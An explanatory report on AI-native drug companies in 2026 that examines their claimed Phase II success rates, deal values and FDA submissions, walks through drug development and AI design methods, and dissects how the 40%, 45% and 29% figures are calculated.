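# AI-native biotechs in 2026: Phase II success rates, deal values and FDA submissions

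## The three figures and the path of a drug through trials

An AI-native biotech is a drug company founded to use artificial intelligence (AI) as its main discovery technology. Older drug companies added AI to methods they already had. Most of the best-known AI-native firms date from the 2010s or later. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports, using figures from the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*, that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Evidence on whether AI-native firms make better medicines than their competitors has therefore only begun to arrive.

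AI-native biotechs advance 45% of their Phase II drug programs, compared with 29% across the industry, according to a November 2026 report that came with a caution about limited data. Phase II is the stage of human trials that looks for early evidence of benefit, and a program is one drug in development for one disease. Investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery reached $46 billion in the first half of 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can be sold in the United States, reported in 2026 that it had received more than 1,500 AI-related submissions. That is probably a running total, since the agency's earlier count of more than 500, cited by the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, went back to 2016.

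Only the 45% describes what happened to drugs in patients. The $46 billion reflects what investors and partners have paid or promised to pay, and the FDA's count reflects how often AI appears in the documents companies send it.

An earlier comparison of this kind used limited data. *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025), from the private-company data firm PitchBook, reported early signs that AI might double historical success rates in trials. Judging by BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the Phase II evidence was a 40% success rate for AI-native biotechs, against an industry average of 29%. Those biotechs had completed ten clinical trials in total.

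### From a target to an approved drug

Suppose researchers want to develop a pill for chronic kidney disease. They start by choosing a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug will act on. They notice that a certain enzyme is unusually active in scarred kidneys, and bet that it drives the scarring and that blocking it would slow the disease. But the enzyme might, for example, be a by-product of the scarring or part of the body's attempt at repair, in which case blocking it would do nothing or make matters worse.

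Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks the enzyme, survives the stomach, reaches the kidney and has little effect on other proteins. They test candidates in cell cultures and animals to see whether they work and whether they are poisonous. It typically takes 2.5 to four years from the start of a project to nominate a preclinical candidate, according to BioSpace, which cites a survey by the research contractor ICON. Insilico Medicine, an AI-native biotech, took 12 to 18 months for each of 22 candidates. The time saved is considerable, but it comes before the expensive trials begin.

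To begin human trials, a company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). An IND is one kind of submission, and the application for approval after the trials is another. The FDA's drug center receives roughly 1,500 first-time INDs a year and approves roughly 47 novel drugs, according to IntuitionLabs. The yearly IND figure resembles the 1,500 AI-related submissions only by coincidence, because it covers all first-time INDs, with or without AI.

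AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites the FDA's typical numbers for the human trials that follow. Phase I involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Doctors raise the dose step by step, watch for harm and measure how long the drug stays in the blood. About 70% of drugs move on to Phase II.

Phase II tests the drug in up to several hundred people with the disease, for several months to two years. Typically some take the pill and others take a placebo. The company has to name in advance the endpoint, which is the measurement that will decide the result. For the kidney pill, this might be the loss of kidney function over a year. About 33% of drugs move on to Phase III. Like that figure, a phase success rate such as the 45% is normally the share of programs finishing a phase that go on to the next one, although some analysts count the trials that met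 their endpoint instead.

In Phase III, 300 to 3,000 patients take part for one to four years. The trials test whether the benefit holds up, often against an existing treatment, and look for side effects too rare to show up in a smaller group. According to the FDA, 25% to 30% of drugs move on from this phase. If the pill does, the company files for approval and FDA staff review all the evidence. They aim to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six months for one with priority status.

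### Why Phase II stops most of the drugs that reach it

The FDA's shares imply that of 1,000 drugs entering Phase I, about 300 drop out in that phase, about 470 in Phase II and 160 to 175 in Phase III, leaving roughly 60 to 70. Phase II accounts for about half of the failures.

By these shares, a smaller percentage of drugs pass Phase III than Phase II, which looks odd. By contrast, according to PitchBook figures reported by BioSpace, 40% to 65% of drugs across the industry pass Phase I, 29% pass Phase II, and the overall probability of success is about 8%. These figures imply that roughly 40% to 70% of the drugs that clear Phase II make it the rest of the way, so Phase II has the lowest pass rate of any stage. Phase I may still stop more drugs in total, because more drugs enter it. The two sets of shares presumably cover different drugs and years, but in both, about seven in ten drugs entering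 Phase II go no further.

The stages before Phase II mainly test the molecule. Laboratory work can show that the kidney pill blocks its enzyme, and Phase I can show that people tolerate a dose high enough to do so, but neither can show that blocking the enzyme helps someone whose kidneys are failing. Animal studies are supposed to give an early answer, but researchers usually have to induce the disease in mice over weeks, while human kidneys scar over decades for reasons that differ from patient to patient. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether blocking the enzyme helps patients, and even a perfectly made molecule fails if that original idea was wrong.

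The AI-native biotechs in PitchBook's comparison had a Phase I success rate of 80% to 90%, compared with 40% to 65% for the industry, but their rate fell to 40% in Phase II. PitchBook's analysts suggested that the high Phase I rate may reflect better choice of targets. That is possible, because blocking the wrong protein can be dangerous in itself and some of that danger shows up in Phase I. But molecules with good drug-like properties would produce the same result, and they seem the more likely explanation, since Phase I tests safety and dose. Better targets should mainly improve Phase II results, which is why the 45% figure has drawn attention.

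Primack and Rychlewski (2026) reported in September, in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that a group of researchers had called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited" in a *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper. The group argues that AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but there is little proof that its predictions hold up in human biology, so AI-derived drugs face the same Phase II bottleneck as all others. Primack and Rychlewski attribute this mostly to the cell data used to train the models, which are sometimes too sparse and more often too messy.

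Failure at this point is also expensive. Bijan Salehizadeh of the investment firm NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry's biggest costs are in Phase II and Phase III. He expects AI to help mostly with peripheral tasks in those trials, such as statistics and writing FDA documents, and much less with the labor of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

### Native, discovered, enabled

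People use three labels for AI's part in drug development, often interchangeably. "AI-native" describes a company. BioSpace describes AI-native companies as those that use AI as a foundational technology, though what counts as foundational is partly a matter of judgment.

A drug is "AI-discovered" if researchers made substantial use of AI to find or design its target, its molecule or both. There is no agreed threshold for "substantial", as AIAIAI.FYI points out, and researchers may use AI for one step or all of them. The count depends a good deal on which step involved AI. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis in the journal *Drug Discovery Today* in which 67 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1%, were AI-discovered molecules, while only 24, or 0.4%, involved a target that AI had found. If Phase II mainly tests the target, those 24 drugs are the more interesting group.

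The term "AI-enabled" comes from the research institute of IQVIA, a company that sells health data and runs clinical trials. It describes any drug program with verified AI involvement, whatever kind of company is developing it. For its yearly review of drug development, IQVIA (2026) compared AI-enabled programs at emerging biopharma companies with programs that did not use AI at companies of the same segment and size. The AI-enabled programs had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the most recent three years. This is lower than PitchBook's 80% to 90% for AI-native biotechs, but the figures don't conflict because the two groups of analysts counted different things.

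The kidney pill shows that a drug can fit some of these labels and not others. If a drug company founded in the nineteenth century designed the molecule with AI software, the pill is AI-discovered and its program is AI-enabled, but the company is not AI-native, so the pill's Phase II result does not affect the 45%. If an AI-native biotech instead bought the rights to an old pill that chemists had found without AI, a tally of AI-native companies' programs could well include it, even though the pill is not AI-discovered.

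### Deals and filings

Understanding the $46 billion figure requires three deal terms. A licensing partner makes an upfront payment on signing, regardless of what happens later, and a milestone payment only if the drug reaches a stated goal, such as a trial start, an approval or a level of sales. The headline value, which companies usually announce, is the upfront payment plus every possible milestone payment.

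A deal's headline value can be far larger than its upfront payment. The blogger Dubach (2026) counts more than $4 billion in headline value for the deals that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that came out of Google DeepMind, has signed with drug companies, but only $82.5 million upfront, or about 2% of the total. Announcements often describe the headline value as "potential". For example, Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, lists a June 2026 collaboration between Insilico and the Korean company SK Biopharmaceuticals at more than $2.5 billion in "potential value". That deal falls within the half-year that the $46 billion covers. Since most drugs fail in trials, partners will never owe most of the payments that depend on an approval.

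Investment is simpler because investors pay cash for shares, as they did when Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026. Venture capitalists had put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies so far this decade, according to PitchBook data cited by Primack and Rychlewski. A half-year total of $46 billion therefore very probably includes large sums that nobody has paid yet.

Most of the submissions are requests to run human trials, and far fewer are applications for approval, according to IntuitionLabs. Readers looking for the count on the FDA's website may find both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" (SI), because the agency is replacing the first term with the second under an executive order of September 2026 (FDA, 2026).

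No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, which its editors last checked on November 18. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA should rule on in early 2027, though the company that discovered it is reluctant to call it an AI drug.

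## How AI is used to choose targets and design molecules

Drug companies use AI to choose targets, screen images of cells, predict how a molecule binds, generate new molecules, predict how the body will handle them, and decide which patients to enroll. The models for these tasks learn from very different amounts of data, and some work much better than others, so AI may help more in some trial phases than in others.

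### Choosing a target

People have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Researchers regard about 4,500 as "druggable", and all approved drugs together act on only 716 targets, according to AlphaGalileo's *Target Identification and Assessment in the Era of AI*, which summarizes a 2026 review. A model for choosing targets ranks genes using several kinds of evidence about each one.

TargetPro, which Insilico Medicine (2026) described in April, covers 38 diseases and combines 22 scores. Some scores come from "omics" data (large-scale measurements of genes, RNA and proteins) and others from text such as scientific papers. The enzyme in the kidney example might rank high because it is overactive in scarred tissue, variants of its gene are more common in kidney patients, and many papers mention it alongside scarring.

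Insilico tested whether TargetPro could recover known clinical targets, and 71.6% of its top-ranked genes were such targets. Large language models did much worse. But most drugs that enter trials fail, so a model can do well on this test by learning which targets drug companies choose. The text scores may also reveal some answers, since researchers write more about a protein once a company has a drug against it. Of TargetPro's new suggestions, 46% are already linked to approved drugs for other diseases, so many apply familiar biology to new diseases.

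The usual mistake at this step is to take a consequence of the disease for its cause. An enzyme's overactivity in scarred kidneys could be either, but inherited variants can sometimes show which it is. If people born with a weak version of the enzyme rarely get kidney scarring, blocking it will probably help others too. Deep Phenotype, in *Sources & Evidence*, cites a 2024 analysis in which programs with genetic support for their target succeeded 2.6 times as often as those without it. Researchers don't need AI to use a clear genetic link, but AI may help them combine many weak ones.

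### Screening images of cells

Some companies start from sick cells instead of a target, so they don't need to know in advance which protein matters. They might switch off a disease gene in a batch of cells, add a different compound to each dish and photograph the results. Anne Carpenter, a biologist at the Broad Institute, explains in *Ask the Experts* that researchers can give a model the raw pixels and many labeled examples, and let it find the features that distinguish one kind of cell from another. The output is a list of compounds that make the sick cells look healthy again.

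The model may also pick up differences that have nothing to do with the disease. In the Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz points out that the same experiment, with the same cells and concentration, can give a different result in another laboratory because of details that seem incidental. Shaywitz also co-wrote the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Even a real effect in a dish may not carry over to patients. Recursion, the best-known company to use this method, reported limited efficacy for REC-994, a drug it found this way, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

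### Predicting how a molecule binds

Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Older "docking" software takes a known protein structure and tries a molecule in many positions. Newer "co-folding" models predict the shape of the two together from only the protein's amino acid sequence and the molecule's chemical structure. They include AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, and the open models Boltz-2 and Chai-1. These models start with randomly placed atoms and move them step by step toward an arrangement like those in their training data, which are mostly laboratory-measured structures from a public archive. They output the atoms' coordinates and a confidence score. Boltz-2 also estimates how tightly the molecule binds.

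These models are much less reliable on proteins and molecules unlike those in their training data. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested four of them on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–molecule pairs released after the models' training cutoff. Their abstract, carried by PREreview, concludes that the models "largely memorise" positions from training. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, the chemist Pat Walters describes an almost linear fall in accuracy as the pairs become less similar to the training data. Many published tests report success rates of 80% to 90%, but some popular test sets contain near copies of training structures.

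Walters also discusses a study in which Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the binding sites of three proteins, either removing the parts that hold the molecule or filling the space with bulky ones. The molecule should no longer have fitted, but AlphaFold 3 still put it within 2.3 angstroms of its original position every time (a chemical bond is one to two angstroms long). It seems to have recognized the protein and put the molecule where molecules usually bind. The evidence is limited to three proteins and an early version of the software, but Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca saw something similar with 16 proteins that have a second, less common binding site. The models often put molecules that belong there into the main pocket.

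Predictions of binding strength have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark from September, tested a co-folding model called Nesso-1 and found that the correlation between predicted and measured strength was about 0.1 for unfamiliar protein families and about 0.5 for familiar ones. Similarity between the test molecules and the training molecules made no such difference. A correlation of 0.5 would help a chemist decide which molecules to make first, but 0.1 is close to useless for ranking them. A model like this can therefore be useful if the kidney enzyme belongs to a well-studied family, but it helps least with the novel targets that AI-native biotechs often say they are pursuing.

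In February, however, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar part of Runs N' Poses. The comparison is small, with 76 pairs in the version hosted on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, but it covers the cases where the older models do worst. IsoDDE also beat physics-based methods at predicting binding strength, without needing a measured structure. Given only the sequence of the protein cereblon, it located a hidden pocket that researchers had recently discovered by experiment. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University called it "a major advance" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic has kept the system and its methods private, so most other companies still use models like Boltz-2.

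Chemists at AI-native biotechs need to know which predictions to trust. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (November 2026) calls this a central challenge and examines, in seven models, whether agreement between repeated runs of the same model could serve as a check.

### Generating molecules and predicting what the body does to them

A generative model takes the shape of a pocket, or a set of molecules known to bind there, and proposes new molecules. Some models assemble atoms inside the pocket by the same gradual process that co-folding models use. Others write a molecule as a line of text, much as a language model writes a sentence. For an antibody, which is a large protein, the software typically designs the backbone first and then a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it.

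A generative model may produce 10,000 to a million candidates, of which a laboratory makes 10 to 100, according to Saram Consulting's *The Generalization Wall* (2026). Many of the rest are impossible or impractical. Saram cites the GenBench3D test, in which at most 11% of the molecules from standard 3D generators had physically valid shapes. Other molecules are valid but can't be made at a reasonable cost. Antibodies can fail for other reasons, such as clumping together, making the solution too thick to inject or provoking an immune reaction.

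Besides binding tightly to its target, a drug has to get into the blood, reach the right tissue, stay there long enough and leave the body without causing toxic effects. Chemists call these properties ADMET, for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. ADMET models use a molecule's structure to predict the results of standard laboratory tests, such as whether liver enzymes will break it down or whether it will block a channel that keeps the heart in rhythm.

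Drug companies had already reduced failures from poor absorption and related problems before modern AI arrived. Deep Phenotype cites a study in which these problems caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000, after companies began running laboratory tests for them early. Software that predicts the results of these tests can save money and let chemists consider far more molecules, but there are fewer of these failures left to prevent. The software will also mostly miss what the tests miss, such as how much of a drug reaches diseased human tissue, which researchers rarely measure.

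### A design loop, worked through

Companies run these models in a loop. The software proposes molecules and scores them, chemists synthesize and test the best, and the results go back into the models for the next round.

To score a molecule on several properties at once, chemists convert each property to a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (ideal) and combine the results. Suppose the team working on the kidney pill uses three properties and cares most about binding:

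$$S = b^{0.5} \times a^{0.25} \times s^{0.25}$$

Here *b* is binding, *a* is absorption, *s* is safety and *S* is the overall score. The exponents are weights that add up to 1. For binding, the team gives a 1 to a molecule that blocks half of the enzyme at a concentration of one nanomolar and a 0 to one that needs 10,000, with equal steps for each tenfold change. The generator proposes thousands of molecules, including these:

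| Molecule | Binding | Absorption | Safety | Predicted score | Score after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 | not made |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Molecule A binds best but is probably toxic. A weighted average would still have put it ahead of B, by 0.68 to 0.65. Multiplying the values prevents that, because one very low value makes the whole score low even when binding is excellent.

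The chemists make B and C and measure how well they bind. B does slightly better than predicted, blocking half of the enzyme at 10 nanomolar instead of 16. C needs 250 nanomolar instead of the predicted 4, so its binding value falls from 0.85 to 0.40 and its overall score to 0.50. Perhaps C contains a ring that never appeared in this kind of pocket in the model's training data. The team retrains the model on both results, and it now gives lower scores to molecules with that ring. The generator then produces variants of B for the next round.

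C's failure is typical, because a generator that searches for high scores will find many molecules whose scores are mistakenly high. These errors become more common the further it strays from known chemistry. In BOOM, a benchmark Saram cites, even the best model's average error was three times as large on molecules outside its training range. Laboratory results help correct for this. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) found that scoring models did worse on unseen proteins, but that even limited data on the protein in question narrowed the gap. This is also a reason to make an occasional molecule that scores badly, since if the safety model is wrong about A, nobody will find out until someone makes it.

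In a well-known early example described in *Digital Alchemy*, Insilico Medicine used a generative model to design six molecules against the protein DDR1 within 21 days. Four bound strongly in laboratory tests and two worked in cells. More recently, Insilico used more than 40 models to propose and rank molecules for ISM0387, a drug that has to reach the brain. It screened 90 candidates and found a lead in six months.

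Researchers from Insilico and the drug company Eli Lilly have proposed letting an AI controller run the entire process from a single written request. Teams have automated individual steps but not yet linked them all. Laboratory work is also hard to speed up. Max Jaderberg, the president of Isomorphic, told Fortune (2026) that it was "humbling when rubber meets the road".

### How much time this saves

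The best-known evidence on speed comes from Insilico Medicine, whose 22 preclinical candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average from the start of the project. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* gives a more exact average of about 13 months, with about 70 molecules synthesized, and a fastest time of nine months. Insilico has since reported 31 candidates, with the same range of times.

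Insilico compares this with a usual time of 2.5 to four years, the range from ICON's survey. That baseline is less solid, and Insilico has given different figures for it. In February 2026 it put the traditional period at three to six years. *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, gives an average of 4.5 years in one place and four to six years, with about 5,000 molecules made and tested, in another. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy Insilico engaged for the listing, supplied both prospectus figures, drawing on its own database, other companies' reports and public data. None of these comparisons matches Insilico's projects with conventional ones of similar difficulty.

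The average also covers only the 22 projects that produced a candidate, so it leaves out any that Insilico abandoned or that dragged on without producing one. A fair comparison would need to leave out the same kinds of conventional projects. Still, AI and automation save a year even if a conventional project takes only 2.5 years and an Insilico project takes 18 months, and they save three years at the other ends of the two ranges.

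Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, suggested to Fortune that AI could eventually cut five years from discovery. That is longer than discovery usually takes, so she is presumably including the earlier research that leads to a target. But companies still have to run human trials. Deep Phenotype estimates that moving a drug from nominated candidate to market takes 108 months, and that AI could remove 11% to 17% of that, mainly by speeding up recruitment and paperwork. Half of the time is spent treating patients and tracking their outcomes.

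### Choosing patients

Some models search health records for people who meet a trial's entry criteria. Slow enrollment is a common problem. Deep Phenotype cites 114 older British trials, of which only 31% recruited as many patients as planned. Faster enrollment gets a company its results sooner but doesn't make them more likely to be positive.

Models that predict who will respond to a drug use genetic markers, scans and medical histories to produce a rule for whom to enroll. Suppose a kidney pill preserves ten units of kidney function in patients whose scarring is driven by a particular enzyme, and does nothing for anyone else. If 30% of the people enrolled are such patients, the average benefit is three units, which a Phase II trial could easily miss. If a model raises the share to 60%, the average benefit doubles to six units, and the trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect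 it.

To predict who will respond to a drug, a model needs data from people who have taken it or a similar one. For a drug with a new target, there may be no such data before Phase II. The company then has to rely on its understanding of the disease, and if that understanding is wrong, it will probably enroll the wrong patients too.

A company can also use AI to decide which trials to run. Insilico's inClinico forecasts Phase II results. The company trained it on data from before 2021 and tested it on trials that reported between January and September 2021. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, it would rank the successful one higher about 86% of the time. A company that used such forecasts to drop its weakest programs would have a higher Phase II success rate without improving any of its drugs.

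### Why better molecules are easier than better targets

Better molecule generators and ADMET models should mostly help in Phase I, which mainly tests the molecule. Better target choice and patient selection should mostly help in Phase II, which mainly tests the target. Deep Phenotype cites an analysis of Phase II failures between 2008 and 2010, 51% of which were due to lack of efficacy.

A drug can fail to show a benefit because its target was wrong, because too little of it reached the diseased tissue, or because the trial was badly designed. Better molecules would prevent some of the failures in which too little drug reaches the tissue, but nobody has measured how common those failures are. So an AI-native biotech with an unusually high Phase II success rate might have better targets, or ordinary targets and better molecules. Addressing these causes together can matter a lot. After AstraZeneca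 became stricter about targets, drug exposure and patient selection, the share of its candidates that completed Phase III successfully rose from 4% (2005–2010) to 19% (2012–2016). The company says the main cause of the remaining failures was a wrong hypothesis about the disease.

AI has made more progress with designing molecules than with choosing targets, largely because the data are better. Binding tests are cheap and fast, and companies and universities have run huge numbers of them for decades. Protein folding also follows the same physics in every species, so a protein structure from a bacterium can help a model predict a human one.

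Disease biology has nothing comparable. *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (Greka, 2026) argues that finding targets depends mainly on predicting how human cells respond when something disturbs them. Deep Phenotype estimates that switching off each human gene in each of a few hundred cell types would take about ten million experiments, roughly a thousand times as many as researchers have done. One of the largest datasets, from the AI-native biotech Xaira, covers 25.6 million cells but only 16 cell types or growth conditions. Animal models can't make up for the missing human data in every disease. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in human patients.

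Daphne Koller, who writes Deep Phenotype, has a commercial interest in this argument as the founder of insitro, a biotech that builds large datasets from human cells. But Shaywitz and colleagues reach a similar view. When they modeled equal improvements at different stages of drug development, better clinical success helped most, especially around Phase II. Yet much of the AI work is on finding molecules that bind, which Shaywitz likens to searching for lost keys under a streetlight.

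Even a complete map of human cells would not show which changes in a cell make a patient better. A model can learn this from the 716 targets of approved drugs and the many targets that failed in trials. Each new example requires a Phase II trial, and when a trial fails, it is often unclear whether the target, the molecule or the choice of patients was the cause.

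## How the 45% and 29% success rates are calculated

Analysts can calculate quite different Phase II success rates from the same drugs, depending on which programs they include, when they stop counting, and how they classify a drug that worked but lost its funding. Whether AI-native biotechs do better in Phase II therefore depends partly on these choices.

A limited search did not find the November 2026 report that gives AI-native biotechs a 45% success rate. Its publisher is therefore unknown, as are the companies it covers, the number of Phase II programs, the cut-off date and the definition of success. PitchBook is an obvious candidate because it compared rates of 40% and 29% in December 2025, but another publisher could have used the same 29%. The earlier figures are easier to trace and are a good guide to what to check about the 45%.

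### The formula

The usual formula uses only programs whose fate in Phase II is settled:

$$\text{Phase II success rate} = \frac{\text{programs that advanced}}{\text{programs that advanced} + \text{programs that stopped}}$$

A program advances when its company takes it into Phase III or, less often, applies directly for approval. It stops when the company abandons it for any reason.

Suppose 20 drugs like the kidney pill enter Phase II. A few years later, six have advanced. Nine have stopped, six because they did too little for patients and three because their companies ran out of money or changed plans. The other five are still in Phase II and have no results yet. The formula gives 6 out of 15, or 40%, but other ways of counting the same drugs give rates from 30% to 57%.

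| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, out of all programs that entered | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Advanced, out of those that advanced or stopped (the usual formula) | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| The usual formula, without the three business decisions | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Met the endpoint, out of those with results | 8 of 14 | 57% |

Leaving out the five ongoing programs makes sense because their outcomes are unknown, but it means a rate calculated early can change a lot. If all five advanced, the final rate would be 55%, and if all five stopped, it would be 30%. The programs that finish first may also differ from the rest. A failed trial can end a program within weeks, while a company with good results may need a year to raise money for Phase III, so an early rate can be too low. It can also be too high, because companies sometimes abandon a drug without announcing it. If an analyst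 counted two of the nine stopped programs as ongoing, the rate would rise from 40% to 46%. These problems are small when most programs ended years ago, but they can be large in a young, fast-growing set like the drugs of AI-native biotechs.

Drugs dropped for business reasons could arguably be left out too, since a company that runs out of money hasn't shown that its drug doesn't work. But weak results make it harder to raise money, and companies often prefer to describe dropping a disappointing drug as a change of priorities. An analyst who accepts these explanations will exclude some real failures. The usual formula doesn't require analysts to judge motives, but it counts some promising drugs as failures. That is acceptable in a comparison as long as both sides use the same rule.

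The last row of the table assumes that all six drugs that advanced had met their endpoints, as had two of the three that companies dropped for business reasons. The third has no result because its company closed before the trial finished. The number of drugs that met their endpoints can also be lower than the number that advanced, because companies sometimes continue developing a drug that missed its endpoint but seemed to help some patients. Some endpoints are easy to meet. The main endpoint in the Phase II trial of Recursion's REC-994 was safety, so the trial could count as a success even though the drug's efficacy was limited.

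Analysts also have to choose between counting drugs and counting programs. If a company tests one pill against scarring in the kidneys, lungs and liver, and it works only in the lungs, an analyst who counts programs would record one success in three, or 33%. An analyst who counts drugs, and calls a drug successful if it works in any disease, would record one success in one, or 100%. This difference affects the comparison between AI-native biotechs and the industry, because the AI figure from before the November report is based on drugs and the 29% is based on programs.

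### Where the 29% comes from

Wright and colleagues at PitchBook took their industry figures from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*. David Thomas and colleagues published this study in February 2021 for the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the American biotech trade association, together with the data companies Informa and QLS. Its exact figure for Phase II is 28.9%.

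The BIO study uses Biomedtracker, a commercial database that tracks drugs through development. It covers 9,704 programs at 1,779 companies and counts 12,728 "transitions" between January 1, 2011 and November 30, 2020. A transition occurs when a program leaves a stage, either by advancing or by stopping, so one program can have several. The study's success rate is an average across all kinds of drugs and all sizes of company, and the sample is large enough that a few doubtful classifications hardly affect it.

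The weakness of the 29% rate is that, by November 2026, its newest data were six years old and its oldest almost sixteen. PitchBook's table still lists it under "current success rate", and BioSpace called it the "current industry average". Few drugs from AI-native biotechs had reached the end of Phase II in the years the data cover. Ideally, an analyst would compare AI-native biotechs' drugs with others tested in the same years, under the same regulators and in the same investment market.

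The old figure may still be roughly right. In a 2014 analysis of 4,451 drugs, mostly from biotech companies, 32% passed Phase II between 2003 and 2011, so the rate seems to have changed by only a few points from one decade to the next. The 29% in the November 2026 report very probably comes from BIO as well, since the number is the same and the study is a standard reference. But an analyst could have calculated 29% from newer data, in which case the figure would not be outdated.

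### The ten drugs behind the AI figure

The 40% in PitchBook's comparison goes back to *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a 2024 paper by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today*. Jayatunga's team screened the pipelines of more than 100 AI-native biotechs and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of research on kidney disease.

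By December 2023, 24 of these drugs had completed Phase I and 21 had succeeded, which is the source of the 80% to 90% range. According to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the paper from the trade outlet HealthManagement, only ten had completed Phase II and four of those had succeeded, which gives the 40% rate. One more success would have raised that rate to 50%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 30%, about the same as the industry average.

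At least 65 of the 75 drugs had no Phase II result at that point. Many had only just begun human trials, because the number of such drugs had been growing by more than 60% a year. The ten were therefore mostly drugs that had entered trials early. Jayatunga and colleagues sorted the drugs by what AI had contributed: the target, a small molecule, an antibody or other biological drug, a vaccine, or a new use for an existing drug. Before 2020, most were existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. By 2023, these "repurposed" drugs made up only about 15% of the pipeline.

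A drug usually takes several years to get from its first human trial to the end of Phase II, so repurposed drugs probably made up a good part of the ten. If so, we can learn little from the 40% about the molecule generators and binding models that AI-native biotechs now use. We might still learn something about how well AI identifies what drives a disease, because proposing an old drug for a new disease relies on a hypothesis about what drives it, and Phase II tests that hypothesis.

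The 75 drugs also differed in how much AI was used to develop them. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that some companies used AI only to find a first promising molecule, while others used it from start to finish. The review also reports that much of the outcome data came from the companies' own announcements, which creates a bias if companies announce good news more readily than bad.

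Neither the kidney review nor the HealthManagement summary explains what counted as success for the four drugs, such as meeting their endpoints or moving on to Phase III. The summary says companies dropped several drugs in Phase II because of changed business priorities or operational problems. If two of the six unsuccessful drugs were in that group, excluding them would raise the success rate from 40% to 50%. If three were, the rate would be 57%.

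### How 40% could be average and above average

Jayatunga and colleagues described the Phase II rate of about 40% as comparable to the historic average of 30% to 40%. They had no obvious reason to understate it. Jayanth, who presents the paper on the website of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, writes that its results "paint an intriguing picture for the future of R&D" and that AI could later do more for Phase II and III. The optimism was mainly about Phase I, where the drugs had clearly beaten the usual range.

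Later reviewers have mostly agreed that the Phase II result was ordinary. For example, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, contrasts the high success rate in Phase I with a normal one in Phase II, but warns that the sample was small and not random.

In PitchBook's report, Wright and colleagues cited Jayatunga's paper and called the 40% "in line with historical averages". But in a table on the next page, they listed 40% as the "future success rate" for Phase II, next to BIO's 29% as the current rate, and calculated an improvement of 38%. They used this and the other rows to project higher overall odds of approval, and concluded that the data justified valuations for AI-native drug companies of about twice those of other companies. The table is dated October 31, 2025, but the Phase II results behind it were almost two years older.

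BioSpace's reporters then compared the two numbers directly, writing that 40% "still tops" the industry average. They attributed the figures to PitchBook's own early analysis and wrote that AI-focused biotechs had completed just ten clinical trials so far. But ten was the number of drugs that had finished Phase II by the end of 2023. By then 24 had finished Phase I, so the number of completed trials was certainly higher. A reader could easily have taken the 40% for a new result that improved on Jayatunga's, when both were based on the same four drugs.

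Both descriptions of the 40% are correct for the baseline they use. The table below shows how far 40% and 45% are from several published baselines, in percentage points. The 33% is the FDA's figure for the share of drugs that typically move on from Phase II.

| Baseline for Phase II | Rate | Gap from 40% | Gap from 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO study, 2011–2020 | 29% | 11 | 16 |
| FDA's typical figure | 33% | 7 | 12 |
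| 2014 analysis, 2003–2011 | 32% | 8 | 13 |
| Range used by Jayatunga and colleagues | 30–40% | 0–10 | 5–15 |

The BIO figure is the lowest of these baselines, so it makes AI look best. It is just below the range that Jayatunga and colleagues used. A 40% success rate is unremarkable against that range, since it falls at the top, but it is more than a third higher than the BIO average. Baselines differ because analysts cover different years and companies, and because some count drugs and others count programs.

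BIO's figure is based on a large sample and a known formula, but comparing it with the AI-native rate is fair only if both are counted in the same way. The 40% counts drugs rather than programs and may define success differently. Until someone recounts the ten drugs as programs, the range of 30% to 40% is a safer baseline for the 2024 figure because it allows for some of the variation between methods. IQVIA likewise found that Phase II success rates for AI-enabled programs were "on par" with those of their peers.

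### From 40% to 45%

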